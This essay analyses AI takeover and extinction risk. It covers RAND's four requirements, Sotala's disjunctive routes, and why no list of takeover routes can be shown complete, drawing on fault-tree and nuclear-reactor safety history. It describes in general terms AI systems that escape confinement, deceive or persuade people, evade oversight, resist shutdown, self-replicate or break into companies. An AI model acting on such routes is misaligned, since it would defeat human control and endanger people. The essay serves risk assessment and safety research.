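One solution is to estimate the probability of each step assuming the earlier ones have succeeded. Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* does this with six premises, whose probabilities range from 40% to 95% and multiply to about 5%. Carlsmith later raised the total to more than 10%. This method is correct but hard to use, because an AI that has succeeded at five difficult things is probably more capable than anyone expected when making the estimate.

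Jackson and colleagues report that most current models treat their quantities as independent, usually without justification. One reason may be that there are many links to estimate, since five quantities form 10 pairs and ten form 45. A Bayesian network, a diagram of how the chance of each event depends on others, can represent these links. But an event that depends on ten yes-or-no conditions could need 1,024 probabilities, one for each combination of conditions.

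#### Sotala's alternatives

In *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, Sotala (2018) argues that most discussions covered only one route, in which an AI becomes superintelligent, escapes and takes over the world. Sotala lists alternatives at each stage. An AI's makers might release it deliberately, perhaps for profit or because they trusted it. A confined AI might also be in control in practice if its advice to a company had never been wrong and nobody wanted to risk their job by ignoring it.

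The AI might not have to be superintelligent either. It could be exceptional in one dangerous field and ordinary in others. It might also act before it was strong enough to take over the world, because a rival AI might move first. Such an attempt could fail and still kill millions of people.

Because there are several alternatives, some kind of disaster is more likely than any one of the stories. But many of them share steps. For example, an AI needs physical power whether it escapes or its makers release it. Suppose that five routes all depend on one step with a 10% chance of success, and that after it each route independently has a 20% chance. Each route then has a 2% chance overall, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 6.7%, compared with 9.6% if the routes were fully independent. Blocking the shared step would stop all five.

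### RAND's study of extinction

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a May 2025 RAND report by Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon, examined routes by which AI might cause human extinction. The team asked whether an AI could succeed in killing everyone, not whether it would try. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer explains that the team tried to disprove its hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. The team began with that hypothesis because people seemed too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed to be wiped out.

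The study looked at nuclear war, disease and deliberate heating of the planet. The team found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction through nuclear war. Even if an AI could launch every warhead in the world, some people would probably survive.

Disease was harder to judge. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for humanity to recover. To cause extinction, an AI would therefore have to find and kill people in communities that had isolated themselves. The team could not rule out extinction by disease, but could not determine whether it was likely.

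Deliberate heating came closest to disproving the hypothesis. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report as calling it a true extinction threat and "a potential falsification of our hypothesis". But the team was unsure how AI would help cause it. The team also noted that threats could be combined, and that survivors of one disaster would be more vulnerable to the next.

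According to the team, an AI would need four things to cause extinction:

- It would need the objective of causing extinction.
- It would have to control the key physical systems involved.
- It would have to persuade or deceive people into helping, and hide what it was doing for long enough.
- It would have to keep running without people to maintain it.

The team concluded that an AI that lacked any one of the four would fail. But the four are linked, because an AI that was very good at persuading people might get them to give it control of physical systems and build the robots that could later maintain it. Vermeer thinks somebody could plausibly create an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

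Vermeer nevertheless opposes shutting down AI development, because people care about its benefits and the danger is so uncertain. The article recommends fewer nuclear weapons, better monitoring for pandemics and more research on AI safety, all of which would help even if AI never threatened extinction.

The need for an objective is the most doubtful of the four. Redwood Research's notes on AI takeover describe AIs that might kill everyone without aiming to, as a by-product of industrial expansion. But those AIs would already have taken over, a possibility RAND's three scenarios do not cover.

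### Control before extinction

Critics of the study reply that permanent loss of control would come first and would itself be a catastrophe. People who seize power seldom kill everyone they want to rule. In May 1940, German bombers killed roughly a thousand people in Rotterdam. The Dutch commander surrendered within a day, which left most of a country of nine million people under occupation. The critics argue that once an AI had permanent control, it could cause extinction by any method and over any length of time.

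The Dutch example is weaker than it looks because German troops were already in the country and had killed more than 2,000 Dutch soldiers in five days of fighting. An AI would need some equivalent of that army before its threats could work. The occupation also lasted only five years, because other countries still had armies that could end it.

RAND asked whether an AI could kill every human, while its critics ask whether an AI could gain power that people could never take back. Both sides could be right, because an AI might be able to take over without being able to kill everyone. RAND's four requirements suggest that takeover would be the easier of the two.

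| Requirement | For extinction | For permanent control |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | To kill everyone, according to RAND | To gain power, perhaps only as a means to something else |
| Control of physical systems | Enough to reach every survivor | Enough to stop people from taking power back |
| Human help and concealment | Until nobody can prevent extinction | Until nobody can reverse the takeover |
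| Survival without people | Necessary | Unnecessary if people keep working for the AI |

In September 2026, Axios listed requirements that fit AI takeover better than human extinction. It reported that AI would have to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding its actions, evading oversight, getting into real-world systems and resisting shutdown. The list doesn't include a wish to kill people or the ability to operate without them.

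Whether takeover counts as a catastrophe in itself is partly a moral question. Barrett and Baum assume for the purposes of their model that it does not, without endorsing that view. Sienicki and Sienicki include it as one of three permanent outcomes, along with extinction and irreversible collapse, and separate the ways of reaching them with a formula:

$$P(E) = P(C)\,(1 - Q) + P(E \text{ without } C)$$

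Here *E* is any of the three permanent outcomes, *C* is a civilisation-scale catastrophe, and *Q* is the chance of avoiding all three outcomes if it happens. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the catastrophe has a 10% chance of happening and that humanity would avoid all three outcomes in 95% of cases, which contributes 0.5% to the total. If there is also a 3% chance of permanently losing control without any such catastrophe, the total is 3.5%. RAND's work helps mainly with the first part of the sum, and only for extinction.

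### Stories that skip the hard steps

Other critics complain that accounts of AI takeover skip the hard steps. Such accounts often explain at length how an AI becomes clever and then give it a new weapon in a sentence or two, with no mention of factories or tests. Some authors define the AI as brilliant at manipulating people without explaining how it would learn to do that.

These critics also distrust comparisons with games. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, quickly mastered the board game Go by playing against itself, but Go has fixed rules and a clear winner. Scientists can't learn how a new material behaves through self-play.

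Chin similarly argues that arguments for sudden takeover typically present catastrophe as the default outcome once a superintelligence exists, without describing a physical route. Jedlička likewise objects that gradual scenarios leave out resistance.

More detailed stories face the opposite objection, that they are very unlikely to come true. Each added detail does make a story less probable, but it doesn't lower the total risk. A burglar is unlikely to break into a particular shop through the back window on a wet Tuesday in March, but that doesn't make the shop safe, because burglars can also come on other days or through the door. Sotala accepts that added detail makes any single story less likely, and answers by counting the other routes.

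That answers the objection about detail well, but not the complaint about missing steps. The shopkeeper knows that burglars can break windows, whereas a missing step in a takeover route may require something no AI could do. If every proposed route depended on such a step, a hundred routes would be no more dangerous than one. But an author's failure to explain a step does not prove that it is impossible.

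There is now evidence for some steps that were once mostly speculation. AI agents have broken into real companies, and in tests models have set up working copies of AI models on other machines. The main gaps in the evidence are in the physical steps, since no AI has kept a factory or a power station running without people. Authors can be specific about these gaps without giving instructions to anyone who wants to cause harm. They can name a step, say who could block it and cite the evidence that an AI could complete it.

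## Why no list of routes can be shown to be complete

Analysts can describe every known route in full and still miss one that nobody has described. In September 1971, thieves rented a shop two doors away from a bank in Baker Street, London, tunnelled up through the floor of its vault and emptied hundreds of deposit boxes. A security review could have assessed the bank's door, locks and guards correctly and still wrongly concluded that the vault was secure.

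A risk model is complete if it leaves out no route that matters. The argument that nobody can show this for AI takeover is short:

1. A route model covers only the routes it contains.
2. Analysts put in only the routes they can think of.
3. An AI more capable than the analysts may see options that they do not.
4. The model may therefore leave out routes that such an AI could use, and studying the model will not reveal them.

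The chance of a takeover by any route is the chance that at least one listed route succeeds, plus the chance that only an unlisted one does:

$$P(\text{any route}) = P(\text{a listed route}) + P(\text{only an unlisted route})$$

Unlisted routes can't lower the overall chance that an AI gains physical power, so the total for the listed routes is a lower bound. If analysts correctly put the listed routes at 2%, the overall chance could be 2.1% or 60%. But if their estimate is too high and the listed routes really have a 0.5% chance, the overall chance could be less than 2%.

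A broad category can cover routes nobody has pictured in detail. "Breaking into computer systems" includes weaknesses that no one has found yet, and it is hard to think of a route that would fall entirely outside the seven in published work. But analysts judge how likely a category is from the examples they can picture, so if they miss some, they will probably underestimate its probability, even though the category still looks complete.

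Analysts could also ask an AI what they have missed. That would probably lengthen the list, but the AI might be less capable than the one they are worried about. If it were just as capable, they might not be able to trust its answer.

### Adding "everything else"

Analysts can make any list formally complete by adding a last category called "everything else". They still need a probability for that category, and they can't work it out from the others. An insurer can estimate how many claims customers have yet to report because it knows how many arrived late in earlier years, but nobody has a similar record of AI takeovers.

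Comparing independent lists would give a rough estimate of how many routes are missing. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a pond by catching some, marking and releasing them, and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Suppose two teams each list 20 routes and 16 appear on both lists. The same method gives an estimate of 20 × 20 / 16 = 25 routes, of which the teams have found 24. If only five appear on both lists, the estimate is 80 routes, of which the teams have found 35. But teams that have read the same papers will miss the same routes, which makes the estimate too low. And no comparison of human lists can count routes that no human would think of.

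People also tend to underestimate the share of cases that a list leaves out. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) describes the best-known test, in which students estimated how many of every 100 cases of a car failing to start belonged to each branch of a fault tree. The tree had six specific branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh for "all other problems". Other groups saw the tree with three of the specific branches removed. Their estimates for "all other problems" should have been higher by the full share of the removed branches, but were higher by only a small part of it.

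| Branches removed | Share given to "all other problems" | Share it should have had, judging by the full tree |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.8% | 7.8% |
| Starting system, ignition, vandalism | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Battery, fuel system, other engine problems | 22.7% | 61.1% |

Experienced mechanics did better, but their figure for "all other problems" still rose only about half as much as it should have. A later study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, also found that people who knew more about a subject were less biased but did not adjust fully. Fischhoff and colleagues found that people gave a cause more weight when the tree split it into two branches, so a route described at length may look more likely than it is.

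*Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) tested three possible explanations for the missing share. People may not think of causes the tree doesn't show, they may be unsure which branch a cause belongs to, or they may trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important. Any of these could affect someone reading a list of routes by which an AI could gain physical power.

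The experiment compared people's judgements with other people's judgements rather than with repair records, so it doesn't show that the answers for the full tree were right. It does show how easily people overlook causes they already know about, such as a car's battery. An AI might use a method that nobody has heard of, which would be even harder to list.

### What reactor engineers left out

Nuclear engineers have argued about completeness for half a century. In the 1970s some American officials wanted to prove that reactors were safe by comparing meltdowns with other disasters, according to *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), a short history from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Norman Rasmussen of MIT led the resulting three-year, $3 million study, which was published in 1975 and estimated that a reactor's core would melt about once in every 20,000 years of operation.

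In response to fierce criticism of the calculations, the NRC appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis in 1977. The group's report, *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978), praised fault trees as a method but said it was "conceptually impossible to be complete in a mathematical sense" when building one. The group thought it mattered more to show with reasonable assurance that the omissions were small. It counted an omission as significant only if it would at least double the overall risk.

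Lewis and colleagues could not tell whether the estimate for meltdowns was too high or too low. They were sure only that the study's margin of error, a factor of five, was too small. In an interview on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, Lewis agreed that the findings might be right but that there was no way of measuring whether they were.

The group disagreed about how much missing accidents mattered. Since 1975 nobody had found one that would double the estimated risk, so some members thought that any omissions would raise it by a small factor at most. Others had "a nagging uncertainty that something will turn up". *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, from the electricity industry's research institute, concluded that the study had probably overstated the risk, and that if it had understated it, the error was less than a factor of four. The NRC withdrew any endorsement it had given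 to the study's executive summary.

In March 1979, six months after the review, a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A valve had stuck open and let cooling water escape, and the operators, misled by their instruments, cut back the emergency supply. Rasmussen's team had identified small leaks and human error as major risks, and Lewis's group had complained that the NRC was neglecting them. But the team's calculation had not allowed for control-room instruments that failed to show what was wrong, according to *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014). The team's list of risks therefore missed an important cause of the accident.

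Benjamin and colleagues counted three core-melt accidents at commercial reactors in about 15,000 reactor-years worldwide, or one per 5,000 reactor-years. That is four times the predicted rate. They attribute only one of the three, Fukushima, to a known risk. With so few accidents, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from slightly below the prediction to about 12 times it. One of the three was at Chernobyl, where the reactor was a Soviet design that the American study did not cover.

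They made similar comparisons for spacecraft, dividing the total risk early in a programme by the part that engineers understood at the time.

| System | Total early risk divided by understood risk |
|---|---|
| Delta rockets | About 1 |
| Atlas rockets | About 3 |
| Space Shuttle, just before the Challenger disaster | About 5 |
| Nuclear reactors | 4 to 10 |
| Soviet Molniya and Soyuz rockets | About 10 |

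Delta did well because its makers had replaced unreliable parts of an earlier rocket, Thor, which failed in five of its first ten launches. Across the programmes, the total risk halved about every 40 flights because engineers fixed each fault after it appeared. People would not have the chance to fix faults this way after an AI takeover.

These ratios may overstate how much the engineers left off their lists, because they include dangers the engineers knew about but underestimated. But an AI seeking power would look for whatever its opponents had overlooked, whereas a rocket does not look for its own weak points. Barrett and colleagues note that traditional hazard analysis works best when accidents come from broken parts in systems that do not learn.

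#### How regulators handle the gap now

The NRC now treats completeness as a separate kind of uncertainty in probabilistic risk assessments, the calculations that developed from Rasmussen's study. Its *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs* (2009, last revised in 2017) separates doubt about the numbers in a model, doubt about how to model something, and doubt about what the model leaves out.

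Some omissions are deliberate. A plant's engineers may not have modelled earthquakes, or may have no agreed way to model ageing equipment or bad management. The NRC expects them either to extend the model or to show, using cautious assumptions, that what they left out adds little to the risk.

That doesn't work for dangers nobody has recognised. For those, the guidance relies on safety margins, monitoring, feedback and corrective action, so the NRC can license a reactor without a complete list of ways it could fail. For an AI agent, a safety margin could mean withholding permissions even when nobody can name a route that would use them. Monitoring and correction would help only while people could still correct the AI.

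### The chance that the argument is wrong

An analyst who calculates that a catastrophe is very unlikely could have made a mistake, and the mistake may be more likely than the catastrophe. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, include this possibility in the calculation. If *X* is the catastrophe and *A* means that the argument is sound, then

$$P(X) = P(X \mid A)\,P(A) + P(X \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A)$$

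Suppose a safety report puts the chance of a takeover at one in a million. There is a 0.1% chance that its argument has a serious flaw, and in that case the chance of a takeover is 1%. The overall chance is

$$0.000001 \times 0.999 + 0.01 \times 0.001 \approx 0.000011$$

The overall chance is about 1.1 in 100,000, or 11 times the report's figure, and nine-tenths of it comes from the possible flaw. Refining the report's own calculation would barely reduce it. Even if the report's estimate fell to one in a billion, the overall chance would still be about one in 100,000.

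A second argument that could fail only for unrelated reasons would help much more. If it also had a 0.1% chance of a flaw, the chance that both were flawed would be one in a million, and the overall chance would fall back to about that level. But two arguments about AI takeover might not be independent, because the same route could be missing from both.

A 0.1% chance of a flaw is probably too low an estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. One of their examples of a flaw comes from Castle Bravo, an American nuclear test in 1954. Scientists expected the bomb to yield four to eight megatons, but it yielded 15 because their model had left out the contribution of one form of lithium. The fallout reached a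 Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died.

Physicists have given probabilities far smaller than one in a million. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), one physicist put the chance that the Large Hadron Collider would cause a black-hole disaster below 10<sup>−40</sup>. The paper argues that this estimate is much more likely to be wrong than the disaster is to happen.

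A flaw in a risk estimate does not mean that the danger is greater. A 1999 analysis of another particle collider put the yearly risk of destroying the Earth through one exotic process below two in a billion. The analysis had about 30 steps, so a one in 10,000 chance of error at each would have given it about a 0.3% chance of being wrong. It did contain a flaw, which nobody noticed until the collider had been running for five years. It treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, but if the Earth had been destroyed, nobody would be here to observe it. Two researchers corrected this and lowered the upper bound on the risk to under one in a trillion.

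The formula makes the most difference when an estimate is tiny, and estimates of AI risk seldom are. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) uses this point to answer people who think that concern about AI rests on minuscule probabilities. With larger estimates, allowing for a flaw in the argument can raise or lower the result. Suppose an argument gives a 5% risk but has a 30% chance of being flawed. If the risk is 20% when the argument is flawed, the overall risk is 9.5%, but if it is 1%, the overall risk is 3.8%. The formula is therefore mainly a warning to anyone who gets a risk close to zero by multiplying together the probabilities of overcoming many obstacles.

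### Moves that nobody can predict

Eliezer Yudkowsky has long used chess to argue that people can't predict in detail what a smarter agent will do. If you could predict every move of a much stronger player, you could play just as well yourself. But you can still predict that the stronger player will win. Yudkowsky argues that people should likewise expect a superintelligence to get what it wants by means they did not foresee. *How will AIs be able to affect us if they’re digital?* similarly attributes the belief that AIs are stuck in a box to "a failure of imagination".

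Games provide good examples of such surprises. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that expert commentators at first took for a mistake, and AlphaGo won the game. The commentators could easily have listed every legal move, since a Go board has only 361 points, but they misjudged the value of this one.

It is harder to show that an AI would win than to show that its moves would be unpredictable. People can predict the winner of a chess game because the players start with equal forces and thousands of past games show who is stronger. An AI seeking power might start with very few ways to affect the world, and the outcome depends on the position as well as on skill. The best chess program, left with only its king, cannot win however badly its opponent plays, because a king alone can't deliver checkmate.

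Critics also object that the claim is unfalsifiable. Whenever someone shows that a route would fail, a believer can answer that the AI would find another. This is a fair criticism of the general claim, but researchers could test a narrower one. Experts would first list every method they thought might work on a set of harmless problems, such as designing a machine part, and AI models would then try to solve them. If the share of successes that used unlisted methods rose as models improved, that would support Yudkowsky, and if it stayed the same, that would count against him.

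The Hugging Face intrusion is some evidence for his view, because OpenAI had not meant its agents to work together or use the internet. But those were surprises in software, not in the physical world.

Another objection is that the argument would apply to any clever human. Nobody can predict a great physicist's next idea, yet great physicists do not take over the world, so being unpredictable is not enough to make someone dangerous. An advanced AI might differ from a physicist by thinking much faster, running as many copies at once, and facing no one of similar ability. Those differences, rather than unpredictability, would then be the reason for concern, and researchers can measure at least the first two.

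### Limits that every route shares

The strongest alternative to listing routes is to look for limits that apply to every route, whether or not anyone has thought of it. A Go champion who can't predict AlphaGo's next move still knows that it will place only one stone. Similarly, every route to physical power needs energy, compute, time and handles. If people could show that an AI would never have enough of one of these, they would not need a list.

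Physicists have used such an argument for particle colliders. Cosmic rays have been striking the Moon for billions of years, often with far more energy than any collider can produce, and the Moon is still there. This is reassuring even about dangers that no physicist has imagined. But Ord and colleagues point out that anything dangerous created by a cosmic ray would fly off at high speed, while the same thing created in a collider might move slowly enough to do harm. Physicists had to add further arguments to cover that case. For AI there is no such natural experiment, since nobody has observed a superintelligence.

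Physical law sets firm but very loose limits on AI. Tighter limits would be more useful, but they depend on assumptions.

| Need | Limit from physical law or definition | Tighter limit | What the tighter limit assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | An AI cannot use energy that does not exist | It has only the electricity its data centre receives | It cannot release energy stored elsewhere |
| Compute | Erasing information takes a minimum amount of energy | A leading model needs a large data centre | Software does not become much more efficient |
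| Time | No signal travels faster than light | A new chip plant takes years to build | The AI needs a new plant and cannot build it faster |
| Handles | Something must turn a decision into a physical effect | People control every handle that could do great harm | Nobody has overlooked a handle, and people keep control |

#### Energy

An AI would not have to supply most of the energy for what it did. If the motors that open a dam's gates use 10 kilowatt-hours and 100 million tonnes of water then fall 100 metres, the water releases about 27 million kilowatt-hours, or about 2.7 million times what the motors used. Limiting an AI's own electricity would therefore do little to limit its physical effects if it could operate the gates.

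#### Compute

At room temperature, erasing one bit of information takes at least about 3 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules. A 50-watt laptop working at this limit could erase about 1.7 × 10<sup>22</sup> bits a second. Suppose each arithmetic operation erases 10,000 bits and a human-level AI needs 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second, the figure Karnofsky used. The laptop could then run about 17,000 such AIs. No real laptop comes anywhere near this, but the obstacle is engineering rather than a law of nature. Computers that avoid erasing information could in principle do better.

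A limit based on current technology would be much tighter but might not last. Suppose researchers found that no dangerous AI could run on fewer than 1,000 chips, and governments monitored every site with that many. The cost of reaching a given benchmark score has recently fallen 13-fold a year. If the compute needed for a given ability fell at the same rate, six chips would be enough after two years. The limit would still be useful as long as governments kept checking whether it held.

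#### Time

A signal traveling at the speed of light could reach the far side of the Earth in less than a tenth of a second, so the limit on signal speed gives people almost no time to respond. Slow work in factories and laboratories gives them more time, but only against routes that depend on it. Very fast production is also physically possible, since some bacteria can copy themselves in about 20 minutes.

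#### Handles

Handles are probably the best basis for a limit. If people could always take back enough of them, no takeover plan would succeed, however clever. A list of dangerous handles is also shorter than a list of ways to reach them. Governments already keep track of some of these handles, including nuclear weapons, large dams and power stations.

But people who follow instructions are handles too, and there are more than eight billion people. An AI might also build new handles, or find a harmful use for something that no one thought to guard. The Baker Street bank knew that its vault had a floor, but thieves still got in through it. Analysts would therefore have the same trouble showing that a list of handles is complete as they have with a list of routes. RAND's four requirements for extinction are also meant to cover every route at once, but they are based on a study of only three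 kinds of threat.

Even so, the assumptions behind a tighter limit are easier to check than the claim that nobody has missed a route. An army, for example, can test whether its crews can still operate their weapons without AI. If they no longer can, people have some warning that the limit has stopped protecting them.

### How much danger an incomplete list implies

The lack of proof that a list of routes is complete is not evidence that the risk is high. Engineers can't prove that they have thought of every way a bridge could collapse, yet most bridges are safe to cross. The proof would be missing whether the true chance of an AI takeover were 50% or one in a billion, so no one can use its absence to judge which figure is closer.

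Ord and colleagues consider a similar worry, that their reasoning might forbid even dropping a pencil because nobody can prove that it won't end the world. They reply that there is no plausible way for a falling pencil to end the world, and that holding on to it seems just as likely to cause a disaster. AI is different because people have described plausible routes and AI systems have completed some of the steps. Those steps are the evidence for concern, and the possibility of unknown routes adds uncertainty.

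Weak evidence does not show that the risk is low either. Uuk and colleagues graded loss of control "weakly plausible" because the tests had limitations, not because they found nothing. They also suspect that striking results were more likely to enter their sample, which would make the evidence look stronger than it is. They advise regulators not to dismiss the risk, but also not to take resources away from risks with better evidence.

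Analysts can show the uncertainty by reporting the total risk from the listed routes separately from their allowance for unlisted ones. If the ratios for rockets and reactors applied to AI, a 2% total for the listed routes would become an overall risk of between 2% and 20%. Nobody knows whether those ratios apply, but readers who prefer a different allowance could substitute it without redoing the rest of the calculation.
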